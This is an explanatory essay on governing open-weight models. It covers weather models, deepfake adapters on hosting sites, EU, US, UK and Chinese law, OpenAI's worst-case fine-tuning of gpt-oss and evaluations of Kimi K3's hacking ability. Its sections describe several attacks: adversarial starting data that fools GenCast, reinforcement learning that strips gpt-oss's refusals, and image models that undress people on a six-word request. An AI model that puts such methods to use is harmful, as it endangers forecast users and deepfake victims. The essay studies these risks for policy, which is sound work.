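Google released its newest model, WeatherNext 3, in August 2026, the same month it opened WeatherNext 2. Customers get WeatherNext 3's forecasts through Google's cloud services, and Google does not list it among the models people can download. Google also forbids customers of its hosted weather models to build a competing product with them or extract their components. WeatherNext 2's open licence has no such ban. Google's decision to sell the newest model after opening the previous one looks commercial, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* page gives no safety reason for it.

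### Accuracy and cost

ECMWF's results are especially useful because the centre also runs a leading physics-based model and has no obvious reason to understate its performance. When AIFS became operational in February 2025, ECMWF reported that it beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. In July the centre added a version that produces 51 forecasts at a time, with gains of up to 20% on measures including surface temperature. ECMWF (2025) put the reduction in energy use at about 1,000-fold and the increase in speed at more than tenfold.

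These are launch figures, and "up to 20%" describes the best case. The learned ensemble also uses a coarser grid than the physics-based system, with points 31 kilometres apart instead of 9. ECMWF runs the two side by side and still calls the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail.

Companies tend to report how often their models win. Google says that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 96% of targets, where a target is one variable at one forecast time, such as temperature three days ahead. Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5* reports 88.9% for the latest version of Aurora. These percentages don't show how large the wins were. They also don't show that GenCast is better than Aurora, because the companies chose their own targets. NVIDIA claims that its global Earth-2 model beats GenCast on the most common variables.

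In tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind found that its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day is enough time to move many people out of a storm's path. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's processors, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible versions of a storm.

Training Aurora takes far more computation than running it. According to Microsoft's *Aurora Forecasting*, the main training took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 GPUs, or roughly 13,400 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning took five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. A ten-day forecast then takes seconds on a single GPU, which Microsoft says is about 5,000 times faster than conventional systems. ECMWF's figure of "over 10 times" is much lower, but it describes an operational ensemble, so it is a better starting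 point for a weather service planning its own.

### Which weather services benefit

Weather services have used these models outside the countries where they were developed. ECMWF publishes experimental charts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather, for example, and the UK's Met Office is working with Microsoft to apply Aurora to climate projection.

The most striking practical success came through a private arrangement, like those between Runway and its robot partners. During the 2025 hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. The center was working directly with Google, and the public could not download the model until the following August. Publishing the weights makes the same tool available to weather services that have no arrangement with Google.

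Many of those are in poorer countries, where a supercomputer is out of reach. NVIDIA promotes Earth-2 as a way for a country to build "sovereign" forecasts that it owns and controls. According to Meteorological Technology International, NVIDIA argues that lower computing needs will let more countries develop their own systems. This is plausible because the smallest version of WeatherNext 2 runs in a free online notebook. But NVIDIA does not name a country that has done this in its announcement, and there is little evidence that poorer countries' weather services routinely use such models.

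Such a service may not need the weights. On 1 October 2025, ECMWF opened its entire catalogue of real-time forecasts, partly to support the United Nations' Early Warnings for All initiative. A forecaster in Malawi or Haiti can download a finished forecast instead of making one. The weights are worth having if the service wants to fine-tune the model on local rain gauges or run hundreds of versions of one storm. Some open models, such as NVIDIA's short-range storm model, would take more work than that. NVIDIA trained it on satellite images of the mainland United States, so another region would need its own version.

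### Military value and false observations

Armed forces used weather forecasts long before neural networks could produce them. In June 1944, Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because his meteorologists expected bad weather. A better open model could help someone plan an attack in the same way, by predicting cloud, wind or rough seas.

But an army that wants tomorrow's wind can use an ordinary forecast or run a conventional model. ECMWF announced in March 2026 that anyone may use, change and share OpenIFS, the portable version of its physics-based model, which it says can run on a laptop (*OpenIFS model now available for all under open-source Apache 2.0 licence*, 2026). Most of the learned models were released before then, so the announcement doesn't show what everyone could download in 2023, though researchers could already apply for an OpenIFS licence. The weights would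 be most useful to a state that expected to lose access to foreign forecasts, but such a state might also lose the data needed to start a forecast of its own. Publishing the weights therefore seems to add little risk from military planning.

A second concern is specific to learned models. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) shows that small, deliberate errors in the starting data can make GenCast predict an extreme event that is not coming or miss one that is. The changes affected less than 0.1% of the measurements, which the paper compares to tampering with one satellite's data. In a test on Hurricane Katrina, the altered forecast no longer showed the storm coming ashore near New Orleans. Statistical checks caught at most about 3% of the manipulations, even under conditions that favoured the defender.

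Publishing the weights matters here because the attack uses them. Without them, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error from a system that issues a new forecast only every twelve hours, so a thousand attempts would take about 500 days. The team accepts that withholding the weights would significantly hinder such attacks but not rule them out.

The experiment differs from a real attack because the team altered the finished starting state, while an outsider could only tamper with observations before a weather service combines them with millions of others. The team argues that it kept its changes within realistic limits, but it did not test them through that process. Weather services also issue new forecasts continually, so an attacker would have to keep up the deception until somebody acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues think this is beyond ordinary criminals but possible for a state.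 *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) repeats their warning of a serious security risk but does not retest their result.

Open weights also let the team find the weakness and publish code that others can use to test defences. Their paper recommends testing models against such attacks, using trusted data in safety-critical work, and delaying large-scale deployment until the data sources are fully trustworthy. Running a physics-based model alongside the learned one, as ECMWF does, gives forecasters a second forecast for comparison. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate in the long run, because a disagreement does not show which forecast is wrong, and the learned model is sometimes the first to predict a real storm.

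### What the numbers stand for

Nobody can withdraw the published weights of GenCast or Wan, but this matters less for a weather model. A manipulated forecast causes harm only if a weather service runs the model on false data and people act on the result. The service can add checks, retrain its model or switch to another, even if other copies remain in circulation. A deepfake can harm its victim as soon as someone shares it, and the victim has no comparable way to protect herself.

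GenCast and Wan generate their predictions by similar methods, so a rule that covered every "world model" would treat them alike. But someone with a few pictures of a particular person can adapt Wan to generate videos of them. The same pictures would be almost no use for adapting GenCast, because its weights encode how wind, temperature and pressure develop. The danger of publishing a simulator depends on what it predicts and what people can do with the prediction. EU guidance also reflects this distinction in its treatment of specialised physical models.

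Licences do not follow this distinction closely. NVIDIA lists Cosmos 3, which can generate people, under the permissive OpenMDW licence. For Earth-2, it still lists the NVIDIA Open Model License alongside Apache 2.0. NVIDIA wrote its own licence with a penalty for bypassing safety filters.

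## Hosting sites and the law: control after release

Alibaba gave up control of Wan's weights when it published them, but others can still make the model harder to misuse. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Wan is one of the models that people use disproportionately for sexual video, and variants of these models spread largely through a few websites. Those sites can delete files and close accounts. Legislators can impose duties on developers, sites, app makers and users, but most of the laws they have passed so far deal more with pictures and services than with weights.

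### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Payment processors can quickly cut off much of a site's income, whereas a victim's lawsuit may take years.

The ban affected a large number of model variants. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had counted more than 34,000 downloadable variants of image models that depicted identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and people had downloaded the full set almost 15 million times. Someone could make one with as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good graphics card.

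404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users soon began an organised effort to archive the banned models, re-uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. These were image models, but users can re-upload adapters for video models in the same way, because they are the same kind of file.

Even so, the ban probably had some effect. If all the re-uploaded models were among the 34,000, they would make up about 15% of that total. This figure is rough because the two counts come from different months and used different methods, and the share that stayed available somewhere was surely higher because other archives exist. But someone who wants a model of a particular person now has to know where to look, and Kamachee and colleagues expect such obstacles to put off casual users. The ban does not affect models that people train at home, such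 as a model of a classmate.

Hugging Face mostly waited for complaints. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted the company's head of communications asking anyone who found such content to report it. She did not answer when asked whether Hugging Face also looked for it. The company then removed some, but not all, of the models whose addresses Transformer had sent. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still on the site.

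If a hosting site removes only what people report, victims and journalists have to find the harmful files. A woman can hardly report an adapter trained on her photographs if its file name doesn't include her name.

### Seven models out of nine

Hugging Face also runs models on its users' behalf. Its Spaces are small applications, mostly made by users, that let anyone try a model in a browser without installing it or owning a graphics card. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Spaces for AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates technology platforms.

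On 25 June 2026 the team collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. A language model then read the source code of those that produce images or video, which numbered nearly 500 according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 3% of these Spaces checked the output for sexual content, and none checked the prompt or the picture a user uploaded. This method would miss a safeguard outside the Space's code, such as a model that cannot produce nudity.

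The team therefore also tested nine models that powered the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by Hugging Face's own search. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request for a topless version. Seven produced one. The team used no tricks, so an ordinary user could have done the same. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the 1.5 million Spaces on the site, but they power the ones a visitor would probably find first.

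To learn what visitors wanted, the team set up its own image-editing Spaces, with no sexual branding. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The report's percentages are of different totals, so the last column converts them into approximate numbers of requests.

| Type of request | Share | Number |
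|---|---|---|
| All submissions | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise, 95% were women. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people. The rest seemed to show ordinary people, though the team could not tell how many of the pictures were themselves AI-generated.

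Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces as sexual, but that is doubtful. People who want to remove a background can choose among many familiar tools, while people refused by a mainstream service have more reason to try an unknown one. Users who get an error message may also reword the request and send it again, and removing exact duplicates would not catch this. A language model sorted the requests, and the team checked only a subset by hand. So the experiment does not establish that three quarters of image editing on Hugging Face is sexual. But even if the model was wrong about half of the 53 requests involving minors, a few unadvertised tools would still have attracted more than 20 such requests in a week.

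Hugging Face told the news agency AFP that it took the report seriously and would act where the study had revealed gaps, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). It also called the claim of a systemic lack of moderation inaccurate and said the study's methods had produced many false positives. According to Hassan's letter, the company reportedly acknowledged to the magazine WIRED a "gap" in how some developers adopt safeguards, and said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

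The technical objection is plausible, because a Space can contain almost any program and no single filter would fit them all. But the site can find tools that undress people in pictures by sending them a test picture, without reading every request. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make such images. A Space's developer could learn to recognise the test and refuse it, but that would take deliberate effort.

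A search for Hugging Face Spaces tagged as not safe for work returned undressing tools, and users had posted comparisons that scored such tools on how well they preserved the victim's face. Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, so it could remove this material without new detection technology.

Hassan asked the company how many such tools it had identified and removed. In France, the government's commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the police unit for illegal online content and the media regulator. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, points out that French criminal law targets whoever spreads such a picture, not necessarily the site that hosts the tool.

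### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

In early September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Roughly $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. The sale had not closed by late October, and NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story, reports that NVIDIA expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Officials at the US Department of Justice have asked whether the sale would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions don't imply wrongdoing and may not lead to any action.

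The purchase would give NVIDIA, which publishes Cosmos, control of a site where people download Cosmos, Wan and many competing models. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to everyone's models and that nobody will need NVIDIA chips to use it. These promises address concerns about competition but don't cover moderation.

NVIDIA could afford to test every popular Space, and it has a reputation to protect. It could also switch on the Cosmos guardrail in every Space that runs the model, which its old Cosmos licence could not do. But its processor business gives it a commercial interest in a large, lightly policed supply of open models. And if it enforced a rule more strictly against Alibaba's Wan than against Cosmos, Alibaba could reasonably suspect that the rule was aimed at a rival.

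### When the EU counts a video model as general-purpose

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer "general-purpose" models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which turn this definition into a rough test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Making the weights available for download counts as placing the model on the market. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

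Developers seldom publish the number of operations, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In a video model, a token is a small patch of compressed video. Wan's network divides a five-second clip at 720p into 75,600 of them. With 14 billion parameters, it reaches the threshold after

10²³ ÷ (6 × 14 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

or about 16 million such clips. Alibaba trained Wan on billions of images and videos. Many were smaller than this, but the larger Wan models almost certainly exceeded 10²³ operations.

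*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a model above the threshold still falls outside the rules if it lacks broad abilities. The law firm Weil reproduces an example from the guidelines in which a developer uses 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, to train a model specifically for weather patterns. Microsoft's Aurora would not reach the threshold, since its 13,400 GPU-hours of main training come to at most 1.5 × 10²² operations.

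### What an open release still owes

Companies that offer general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Open releases can be exempt from the first three requirements. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model freely. Wan 2.1, which Alibaba published under Apache 2.0, appears to meet these conditions. MiniMax's H3 probably does not, because its licence limits commercial use to companies below a certain revenue.

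The two remaining duties, a copyright policy and a training summary, do little to protect a person shown in a deepfake. The copyright policy protects studios whose films a developer might use for training. The summary may help outsiders guess what a model has learned, but a developer can train on a collection full of sexual video and still comply by summarizing it well.

Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules, and open releases are not exempt. The extra duties include model evaluations and reports of serious incidents (European Commission, 2025). The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb, a model of Wan's size would reach that threshold after training on about 119 trillion tokens, equivalent to 1.6 billion five-second clips at 720p. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, but only if its capabilities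 or impact match those of the most advanced models. A video generator popular for sexual deepfakes doesn't obviously fit that description. Even the lower threshold, which the Commission associates with models of about a billion parameters, might not have covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is slightly smaller.

People who fine-tune a model take on these duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and almost nobody does. A hobbyist who trains an adapter for 15 minutes on a card that performs 100 trillion operations a second uses 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. If the original model took 10²³ operations to train, the threshold is about 370,000 times as many as the hobbyist used.

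The European Commission sets this limit high to spare small developers paperwork, which is sensible for a robotics start-up. The high limit also exempts people who make sexual adapters from duties under this part of the Act, even though an adapter may be more dangerous than the model it modifies.

### Does the European ban cover weights?

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned some tools. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban applies to AI systems designed to create sexual or intimate content without the consent of the person shown, and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing it. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM.

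The AI Act bans marketing, putting into service or using certain systems, and it treats a model as one component of a system. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. Read this way, the ban does not cover a file of weights on its own, whatever the model can generate.

That reading leaves some releases in doubt. Developers often publish weights with code for running them, and sometimes with a simple web interface, and a lawyer could argue that such a package is already a system. The ban is too new for courts to have decided this. If they accepted the argument, Alibaba could presumably avoid the ban by leaving out the interface, and volunteers would write one within days.

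The ban applies more clearly to anyone who builds something with the weights, because a Space or an undressing app is a system. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under its bans. So a hobbyist who offers Wan to Europeans through a web page without safeguards can no longer rely on the open licence for an exemption. AI Forensics found no output check in about 97% of the Spaces it audited. Any of those that can make sexual images of real people may now be illegal to offer in the EU.

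Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the ban also targets users who create such images, but the AI Act does not impose its duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to deal with them. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who produces or alters sexual material of this kind and then makes it public. Someone who makes a deepfake but does not make it public may therefore escape both the ban and the directive, unless national law goes further.

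### From an export rule to takedown notices in the United States

The US government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department issued an export rule usually called the AI diffusion rule. Under the rule, companies would need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to much of the world. The rule did not cover published weights or closed models less capable than the best open one.

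A company would thus have needed permission to send such weights to a partner in Brazil, but not to post them for everyone. This makes some sense, because an export licence cannot protect something anyone can already download. But the rule gave the government no say over the decision to publish. World models were far below the threshold anyway. The largest Cosmos 3 model would have needed about 260 trillion training tokens to reach it.

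On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 says that whether to release a model openly is fundamentally up to the developer, and it calls on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It puts more weight than NTIA's 2024 report did on encouraging American companies to publish their models, so that other countries build on those instead of Chinese ones.

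The US Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made images. The penalty is up to two years in prison for images of adults and up to three for images of minors. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

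The law gives victims a practical way to get an image removed, whether it came from Wan, Grok or a hosted app whose maker nobody can find. If someone posts a sexual video of a woman and also uploads the adapter that made it, she can demand the removal of the video, but probably not of the adapter, because the adapter is a table of numbers that depicts nothing until somebody runs it. Its owner can then make another video the next day. Transformer noted in June 2026 that the United States had not explicitly banned the distribution of such tools.

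### Tools and tests in the United Kingdom

British legislators also targeted the tools. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate CSAM. The government later promised to ban nudification tools too. Transformer reported in June 2026 that legislation against distributing them had passed but had not yet been implemented.

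The bill's wording on CSAM tools covers more of a model than the European ban does. The bill defined such a tool as anything, including a program or "information in electronic form", that someone has made or adapted to create the material. Weights are information in electronic form, so the definition would cover an adapter trained on pictures of a known victim, even without an interface, and a version of Wan that an offender had fine-tuned to create CSAM.

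The original Wan would not, because Alibaba made it for general use. This distinction between a model and its abusive derivatives is workable, but it depends on proving what somebody made a file for. That is easy when the file's name makes its purpose obvious and the training pictures are stored beside it. It is harder with an adapter described as improving "realistic anatomy", which could be meant for people who draw invented adults or for people who abuse children. Examining the weights alone may not show which.

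Testing whether a model can produce CSAM involves trying to make it do so, and a successful attempt creates illegal material. This is partly why Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting approved testers, including AI developers and organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, carry out such tests legally under set conditions.

This removes a good excuse for not testing, but it does not require anyone to test. It could make the most difference before an open release, but Alibaba, NVIDIA and Runway are all based outside Britain, and British permission does not protect their engineers under the laws of the countries where they work.

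### China regulates the service

China has no single AI law, and its main rules apply to services. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer it as a service to the public in China. They exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company that runs Wan as an app must therefore keep illegal content out of its output. It is less clear that uploading the weights to a foreign site counts as offering a service in China.

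Under separate rules from January 2023, a service that lets people edit faces or voices must prompt its users to get the consent of the person they are editing. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-made content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Someone who runs Wan at home can skip a label that an app would add automatically, but the labelling rules also require people who post AI-made content to declare it.

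At the start of 2026, China's policy was to encourage publication. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source communities, and changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 support AI research and call in general terms for risk monitoring and ethical standards. Neither measure requires a model to pass a test before its developer publishes the weights. The American and Chinese governments have each treated open weights partly as a way to win foreign users, so neither has much reason to restrict them first.

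### Wan, Cosmos 3 and Praxis-1 under these rules

| | Wan 2.1 | Cosmos 3 | Praxis-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose under EU guidelines? | Almost certainly, for the 14-billion-parameter versions | Almost certainly | Uncertain |
| What the developer owes in the EU | Copyright policy and training summary, by 2 August 2027 | The same, from the day of release; more if training exceeded 10²⁵ operations | The same if the model counts as general-purpose |
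| What someone who offers an app built on it owes in the EU | Reasonable safeguards against NCII and CSAM | The same | The same if the app shows generated video; safety duties for a robot |
| US federal limits on publishing the weights | None specific | None specific | None specific |
| UK offences for AI tools | Only for versions made or adapted for abuse | The same | Unlikely to apply |
| What these rules leave uncovered | Publishing a model that can easily be adapted for deepfakes | Removing the guardrail for private use | Publishing a model that others adapt for weapons |

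Wan 2.1 has the longest deadline because Alibaba published it before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Cosmos 3 and Praxis-1 came later and get no such delay, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Whether Cosmos 3 also passes the threshold for systemic risk is hard to judge from outside. If all 64 billion parameters of the largest version were used for every token, training would reach the threshold at about 26 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's 348 million training videos would provide roughly that many if each supplied one five-second clip at 720p, divided into tokens the way Wan does it. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, so NVIDIA's own figure is needed to settle the question.

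It is unclear whether Praxis-1 counts as a general-purpose model under the EU's test. It generates video in response to an instruction, which suggests that it does, but the video is used to move a robot, and Runway could argue that this is a specialised task like transcription or weather forecasting. The opposing argument is that a model which can pick up peppers, sort parcels and learn to control new machines is fairly general. The Commission's examples were written mainly for text, sound and images, and give little help with a model whose main output is movement.

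The answer would change little about safety, since it only decides whether Runway owes a copyright policy and a training summary. The company that builds the finished robot is responsible for its safety. EU machinery law already applies to that company, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a warehouse robot running Praxis-1 breaks someone's arm, the injured person can therefore make a claim against the robot's manufacturer, which can be located and is probably insured.

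No comparable control applies to deliberate misuse by an armed group, which doesn't certify its machines. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could fine-tune Praxis-1 for a combat robot without any duty under the Act. Export controls usually govern technology with military uses, but American export law generally does not apply to information that its owner has already published, so Runway needed no export licence to let anyone, including a foreign army, download the weights.

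## How the debate differs from the one over language models

Lawmakers and researchers who write about open weights usually have language models in mind. These models generate text and, when connected to other software, can also search the web and run commands. The main fears are that one could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have tests for both dangers, and the best example of their use on an open release is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a language model whose weights it published in August 2025.

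### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change first. They therefore trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch.

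The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. In this method, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Refusals fell to almost zero, while the model kept its scores on general tests.

For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions to practise on. In one exercise, OpenAI's closed model o3 put mistakes into laboratory instructions and gpt-oss had to find them. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from competitions in which contestants try to break into deliberately flawed software.

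In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" danger threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of this, so a model no better than o3 should fall short too. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on models that anyone could already download.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
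|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The hacking practice barely improved the model's results. The original model never refused these puzzles, and it failed mostly through general incompetence, such as wasting time on slow commands. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. An unreliable robot could likewise be useful for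 tasks that allow many attempts, but probably not for tasks where its failures would be noticed.

OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Weak points of the test

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This error makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step beyond those models than it was, so it hardly counts against the decision to publish. But the team may also have underestimated gpt-oss. They used small training sets and basic tools, and a real attacker could put back some of the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for the real task.

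The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks. In biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking a closed model. A real attacker would have to get past o3's safeguards on OpenAI's servers, where the company can notice and close the account. Even if two models are equally capable, the one anybody can run in private may be more dangerous.

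OpenAI also chose most of the tests and had a product to release, although it brought in SecureBio and published its method. OpenAI's own team warns about the problem of small steps.

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. They checked the documents of ten widely downloaded language model families and six families of image and video generators, and found that only OpenAI reported testing a modified model. Six of the language model developers mentioned curating data for safety, as did the developers of two of the generators, FLUX and Wan.

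### Kimi K3 and its successor

In OpenAI's test, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. Within a year an open model sometimes could, though in a different simulation. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive.

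The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking and places K3 significantly below the latest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the figures. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 scored 32.2% for how far it got towards exploiting them, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

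K3's safeguards did not block any of this, so an attacker would have no refusals to remove. But The Decoder describes no attempt to train the model to hack better, which is the harder part of what OpenAI did. The security firm Irregular also tested K3 as a hacking agent. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, calls K3 substantially more reliable than the open models the firm had tested before.

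In October, Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. This time it removed hacking material from the training data and the practice exercises but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

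On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks without the measures meant to reduce its hacking skills, and the version intended for release solved 81.0%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The measures therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. They also moved K3.1 Pro from above to just below the best open model on the list, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

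Moonshot thus assessed marginal risk before publication, and few developers can show a comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions. But it used a rival's recent release as the baseline, and repeated comparisons of this kind allow small increases in risk to accumulate. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and The Indian Express mentions no test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points.

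Governments are also paying more attention to hacking. In July, Xi Jinping was still encouraging open source at a conference in Shanghai, according to The Wire China. In October, China published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws.

### Removing knowledge from text

The strongest evidence that filtering can protect an open model comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without text related to biological weapons. Their filter first checks each document against a list of specialist terms and keeps those that contain fewer than two. This step clears more than 90% of the collection with very little computation, and a small classifier can then judge the rest. In the strictest version,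 the team removed every document the list had caught, about 8% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

On questions without multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance at weapons-related biology, and the team saw no drop in performance on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

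This attack is still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, because the public collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to build.

Filtered models could still answer well when the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so a search tool would undo much of the protection. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal response to a subject, prevented models from using the passage in this way. No defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

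Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several collections of biological text for gpt-oss, but the model's biology scores were not visibly different from those of o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. This is possibly because half of a large collection is still plenty to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as being offensive, that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

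In practice, sexual imagery behaves more like a tendency, though it fits neither category neatly. A video model can learn most of what a body looks like from swimmers, dancers and statues, and fine-tuning only has to supply the rest, using material that is plentiful and free. An attacker needs about 20 pictures of the victim rather than a $200,000 collection of scientific papers.

Material that users supply is also a bigger problem for video models than for language models. Some versions of Wan start from a still picture, so a user can give the model a photograph of someone it never saw in training, just as a user can give a language model a page of a textbook. Filtering the training data can't prevent this.

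### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list five groups of technical problems, 16 in all, that developers of open models have yet to solve. Their paper covers language models more than any other kind, but each group of problems has a counterpart for world models.

| Group | What remains unsolved | A case from world models |
|---|---|---|
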